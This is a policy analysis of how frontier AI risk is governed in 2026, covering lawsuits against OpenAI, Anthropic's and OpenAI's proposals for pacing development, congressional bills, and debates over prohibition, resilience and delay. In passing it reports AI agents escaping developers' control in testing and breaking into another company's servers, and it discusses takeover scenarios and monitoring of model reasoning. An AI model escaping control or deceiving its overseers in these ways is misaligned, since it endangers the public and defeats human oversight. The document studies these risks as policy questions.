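Incident reporting has a similar gap. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the incidents that developers must report to the state include a loss of control that causes death or injury. An escape that hurts nobody doesn't fit that category, though it could fit another if the model used deception in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. According to California's suit, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, while it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. If the two counts use the same definition, which they may not, the public had heard about roughly a third of the incidents.

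SB 53's fines are unlikely to stop anyone from speaking openly about risk. They apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for which $1 million is less than 0.2% of revenue, and the good-faith exception protects honest estimates. Florida's motion is a bigger deterrent to speaking openly, because it uses warnings by OpenAI's own leaders as evidence against the company. Tom's Hardware reports that the motion quotes Paul Christiano, a new board member, who sees "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term and doesn't think OpenAI is on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. A company's lawyers could easily conclude that board members should keep such views to themselves.

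Companies can also face legal trouble for staying silent about risks. Florida accuses OpenAI of failing to warn people as well as of misleading them, and investigators can demand internal documents that show what a company knew. A public warning may even help a company, which can argue that users knew about the risk. On balance, these laws probably give companies a reason to warn their customers. They do much less to protect everyone else, because consumer law is mainly about what buyers believe, and a victim of a pandemic or a cyberattack may not be a customer.

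Legislators could protect frank risk estimates more directly. American securities law already protects many company forecasts from private lawsuits if meaningful warnings accompany them. But companies respond by listing every conceivable danger, and readers learn to skip the list. A similar protection for AI developers would work better if it covered specific statements, such as a probability with its time period and supporting evidence, but not vague warnings.

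### Admissions and advertisements

In a statement answering the eight states, OpenAI said that "no system can be perfect" and called its protections for young users "industry-leading", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The two claims are consistent, but "industry-leading" is only a comparison, so a parent can't tell from it how often the protections fail.

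Other statements are harder to reconcile. In April 2025 Altman said that developers learn to build safe systems by releasing them while the stakes are relatively low, which implies that some of the learning comes from failures in public use. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. Florida's complaint describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and manage people's healthcare, and alleges that the advertisements didn't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

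Florida's test depends on what a reasonable consumer would understand, and few people who see an advertisement will ever read a system card. OpenAI can reply that it publishes long documents about its models' failures, but a warning in a technical report does little to correct an impression the company creates elsewhere.

American rules require prescription drug advertisements to give a fair balance of benefits and risks, so a company can't advertise a drug's benefits on television and disclose its side effects only in a leaflet. Under a similar rule, a company that showed ChatGPT giving health advice in an advertisement would also have to say there how often that advice is wrong.

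## Can capabilities grow while exposure stays acceptable?

Anthropic and OpenAI both want to keep making their models more capable, and in November 2026 both published proposals for limiting the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero but that the right choices can make them very small. If he is right, capabilities can grow while people's exposure to severe harm stays acceptable. That conclusion needs five premises:

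- Developers notice dangerous abilities before these cause severe harm.
- Adequate safeguards exist or arrive in time.
- Developers stop when the safeguards are missing.
- Rivals follow the same rule.
- Someone entitled to set the limit sets it.

Someone who is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be only 59% sure that all of them hold. But the premises aren't independent, because a company in a hurry is more likely both to overlook a danger and to continue after finding one. They also fail in different ways, and not every failure leads to harm.

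### Developers notice dangerous abilities in time

Almost four weeks before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that the model might have reached the company's Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Accidents have also been fairly mild so far. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident leading laboratories had recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

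The Hugging Face break-in alerted the whole industry and did little damage, but OpenAI learned what its agents could do to another company's servers only after they had done it. In September, Amodei worried in the first *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If abilities grow that fast between incidents, the next one may do far more damage.

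*Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives another reason to expect surprises. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this, and lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A log-perplexity of 0.99 therefore means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−0.99, or 37%, assuming natural logarithms.

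| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | About 50% | Unknown |

The scores of the model behind the original ChatGPT and a model that solves open problems in mathematics differ by ten percentage points. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these scores. He expects more transformative abilities in the last range of scores, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today. This is strong evidence against the premise, because he has seen more of OpenAI's unreleased models than any outsider.

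If this premise alone fails, the other protections can all be in order and still go unused, because nobody adds a safeguard or stops a training run over an ability that nobody has found. The model then runs with protection meant for a weaker one. Measures that don't depend on identifying the ability, such as keeping models in training off the internet, would still limit the damage.

### Safeguards arrive in time

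Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because there was little to study. The models of the time couldn't deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Researchers can learn from today's models both how to build AI well and what goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving over 100 more, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws. These figures measure effort, but they don't show how many flaws remain or whether anyone knows how to align a much more capable model.

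The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but finds no explanation of why Amodei believes people can build far more capable ones safely. Pachocki thinks AI could bring many fundamental advances in pretraining, the prediction stage of training, as soon as 2027. He thinks AI should also speed up work on alignment and monitoring, but probably not enough to let developers use all of that acceleration.

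Some invented numbers show how the gap could grow. Suppose models reach a new level of danger every 12 months, and researchers need nine months to build the safeguards for each level. AI then makes capability research twice as fast but safeguard research only 1.2 times as fast. New levels now arrive every six months, but the safeguards for each take seven and a half months to build. If researchers work on one level at a time, they fall another month and a half behind with each level.

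If this is the only premise that fails, nobody has to get hurt. Developers see that they lack safeguards, and they and their rivals all stop. Exposure stays acceptable, but capabilities stop growing, perhaps for many years.

### Developers stop when safeguards are missing

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and withheld a finished model. Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January to protect the weights better and improve alignment. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then, and that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. A pause is better evidence for the premise if it comes before anything has gone wrong.

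Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* replies that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when the work is good enough. The company had already told investors about the delay in an October filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the post accepts that there was some delay. But Anthropic's commercial models came out during the same months, and a six-week delay doesn't show what Anthropic would do if the safeguards took two years.

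Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But the people who would make that judgment would also lose by stopping. A trigger that outsiders could observe, such as failing a test specified in advance, would be much more convincing.

If only this premise fails, a developer knows that its safeguards are inadequate and goes ahead anyway. Exposure rises, but the evidence exists inside the company, so somebody else could act on it. This is the main reason for embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access like an employee's. Government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff in a similar way. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised such access, though thezvi reports that neither has fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

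### Rivals follow the same rule

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported Amodei's September call for a slower pace. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a safety agreement described in Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

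Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports Senator Adam Schiff's view that such promises won't last, because a company that puts safety first risks falling behind. Amodei warns that one company backing out is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

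Chinese developers did not sign. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Alberto thinks that two American companies are far enough ahead to slow down without losing their lead. If he is right, a rule that binds only American companies could work for a while.

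If this is the only premise that fails, the least careful developer largely determines the risk. Suppose five careful developers each have a 0.01% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and a sixth has a 1% chance. The combined chance is about 1.05%. If the five careful developers shut down, it falls only to 1%, and it could rise if their customers and researchers move to the sixth.

### Someone entitled sets the limit

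OpenAI says that how far AI should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer". For now, companies choose their own capability thresholds and decide whether their safeguards are good enough. Legislators have a better claim to make those decisions, at least for their own countries, and several are trying to.

If only this premise fails, the risk may still be as small as the companies promise, but the people exposed to it would not have accepted it. There is also a practical danger, because a company that sets its own limit can loosen it.

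### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei doesn't ask people to rely on companies' promises alone. His November essay proposes five principles for American legislation, and Mynavi News describes them in detail:

- Developers must assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
- A government agency or a licensed third party must test models and audit developers. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities can block its training, internal use or release.
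- Independent evaluators get access like an employee's.
- Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one, and regulators can extend the wait.
- The authorities can block a model that reaches a given level of ability without safeguards to match.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself. If training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations of models a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. The real numbers would be lower because training does take time, but the wait slows developers only if they would otherwise move on to the next model sooner.

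Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety organisation, says that nothing in the proposal would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Yoon and also reports a complaint from Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI that Anthropic's lobbying contradicts the essay.

That complaint concerns a draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress before the essay came out. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 counts as catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge, and no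 other agency could suspend a model.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out some ideas about pacing because they were too new to turn into legal language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi answers that a company circulating a bill is asking for what the bill contains. The best test of Amodei's essay will be whether Anthropic supports a bill that includes all five principles.

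### OpenAI's two principles

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared on 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They propose limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

The limit on intelligence is a bigger change from earlier policies. OpenAI reasons that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. A developer therefore couldn't exceed the limit on the strength of good alignment results alone. In Guide 51's terms, the limit restricts the hazard itself, whereas a rule about safeguards restricts the residual risk. The limit could still rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

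For the other principle, OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. It wants the test for passing the first threshold to focus on whether developers can monitor the model, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

A perplexity limit can be set without knowing which dangerous ability is coming. A limit at 0.70 would stop developers before the range where Pachocki expects surprises. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from later stages of training and from reasoning. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would not have stopped most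 of that progress.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief says different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI measured its scores on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. A shared set of test texts, held by an independent party, would partly solve this problem, but developers would have to be kept from training on it.

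Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki didn't name a first limit or a starting date. OpenAI's proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested capping the yearly growth in AI capability and creating an international authority to inspect developers. More than three years later, OpenAI hasn't proposed a figure for the cap.

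### Standards written by the industry

The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to set common standards and best practices, and Altman wants them to discuss perplexity as part of that work. An industry standards body could move faster than Congress, and its members know the technology. It could also help careful companies by setting the same rules for their rivals.

A standard that companies write together would be hard to enforce. They have little reason to choose a limit that would stop their own next models, and a member that objected could leave. The White House has added some pressure through its task force on superintelligence, which gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. An auditor can report that a company broke a standard, but someone else needs the power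 to stop the company.

### Three bills in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, and none had become law. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Sponsors and status | Who examines models | Distinctive power |
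|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Two Democratic representatives and one Republican; a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |

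The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, came from a package that would have overridden some state laws for three years. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let a federal AI centre require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automating that research. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, those measures would not begin until July 2028, after the year in which Pachocki thinks progress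 could surge.

Democrats won large gains in the November elections, so the next Congress may be more willing to pass such bills. But Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Prohibition until people can control it

Others think developers should not build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, under any of these rules. A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international halt, which governments could verify by tracking the specialised chips that frontier AI needs.

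Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a summary that defines superintelligence partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Current models already do so in some fields, so the law would have to specify in how many fields a system must do so to qualify as superintelligence.

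These proposals avoid having to estimate residual risk. A regulator would only have to decide whether a system is too capable, not whether its safeguards leave a 1-in-1,000 or a 1-in-a-million chance of disaster. But the regulator would still need to predict a model's ability before anyone trains it, and Pachocki's experience suggests this is hard.

Supporters of a halt mainly doubt that safeguards will arrive in time, and they also don't trust companies to notice the shortfall and stop. Someone who shared only the doubt about safeguards could accept Amodei's proposals, because a regulator that applied them strictly would end up imposing a halt.

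### Institutions and resilience first

In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan say they expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast its effects spread. They want to reform institutions, and they consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

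Resilience reduces the harm an incident does. Hospitals with offline backups can recover from a cyberattack, and a country that can detect an outbreak early and make vaccines quickly will lose fewer people. These measures help whether the model involved was stolen, Chinese or released by a careless company, so they don't depend on developers stopping or on rivals following the same rule. They also help if a model has a dangerous ability that nobody expected.

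Resilience helps only with events that people can recover from, which excludes extinction and a permanent loss of control. Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier *AI as Normal Technology* calls the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and argues that keeping control of AI requires no drastic policies. Readers who agree can rely mostly on resilience. Those who think loss of control is a real possibility also need other measures, though they still have good reason to want better vaccines and backups.

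### Opposition to regulation

In September, Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever before requested regulation that would bankrupt them. His administration prefers voluntary commitments, and he has argued that strict rules could slow American progress while China catches up.

His government has still used considerable power over AI. CNA reports that in June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect make the administration's current approach official. Congress has not passed a law setting out when a government should stop a model, so companies and the public can't easily predict or challenge such a decision.

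### How each position decides

| Position | Who decides | On what evidence | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments | The company's leaders | Its own tests and safety cases | Only over its own models |
| Amodei's principles | Public authorities | Risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators | Training, internal use and release |
| OpenAI's principles | Society sets the final limit; the rest is open | Perplexity, other tests and proof of monitoring | Left open |
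| Prohibition | Legislators or an international agreement | How capable a system would be | A ban on development |
| Resilience first | Many institutions | How people use AI and what harm results | Mostly over particular uses |
| Voluntary accord | The companies, with auditors | Shared standards | None in law |

The most important difference is who has to prove what, which matters most when experts agree on the evidence but their estimates of a model's risk fall on both sides of the limit. Under a licensing law, the developer would have to show that the risk is acceptable, so the uncertainty would probably keep the model off the market. Under Anthropic's October draft, the government would have to show a judge that the danger was foreseeable and imminent, so the same uncertainty would probably let the model through.

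### What delay costs

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, slowing AI down will also lead to deaths. As an illustration, if AI would eventually prevent 1% of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, and a six-month delay postponed all of that benefit, about 300,000 people would die whom AI could have saved.

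In a population of eight billion, a 1-in-27,000 chance that everyone dies has an expected toll of about 300,000 deaths. Even without counting future generations, the delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 27,000. Reducing that probability from 1% to 0.9% would save an expected eight million lives, about 27 times as many as the delay would lose. But if developers learned nothing useful in those six months, the delay would cause 300,000 deaths without improving safety.

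Delay could also move development to less careful companies or countries. Amodei proposes making it harder for China to catch up by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off remote access to data centres. American developers could then use part of their lead to work on safety. This works only while the delay is shorter than the lead, and nobody knows exactly how long the lead is.

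The risk of helping China is a good argument against an American halt that China doesn't join, but not against an international one. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, the disagreement is mostly about whether governments can agree and check on one another. If he wouldn't, he must be relying on AI's benefits and on his belief that people can build it safely.

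### Errors that nobody can correct

People can learn from a failure only if they survive it, so a developer that misjudges a system capable of ending humanity gets no second attempt. Governments can lift a delay that turns out to be unnecessary, so delay is safer if misjudging the system and delaying needlessly seem about equally likely.

This argument most strongly supports a pause that can be lifted, because a permanent ban would be harder to correct. *AI as Normal Technology* warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. Deaths caused by delays to new medicines would also be irreversible, although humanity would survive them.

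The scientific consensus that the 2025 statement requires could take a very long time to reach. Researchers learn how to control capable systems partly by studying them, so a halt might keep them from gathering some of the evidence needed to end it. Supporters of a halt can answer with Amodei's own argument for slowing down, that existing models offer far more to study than anyone has had time for.
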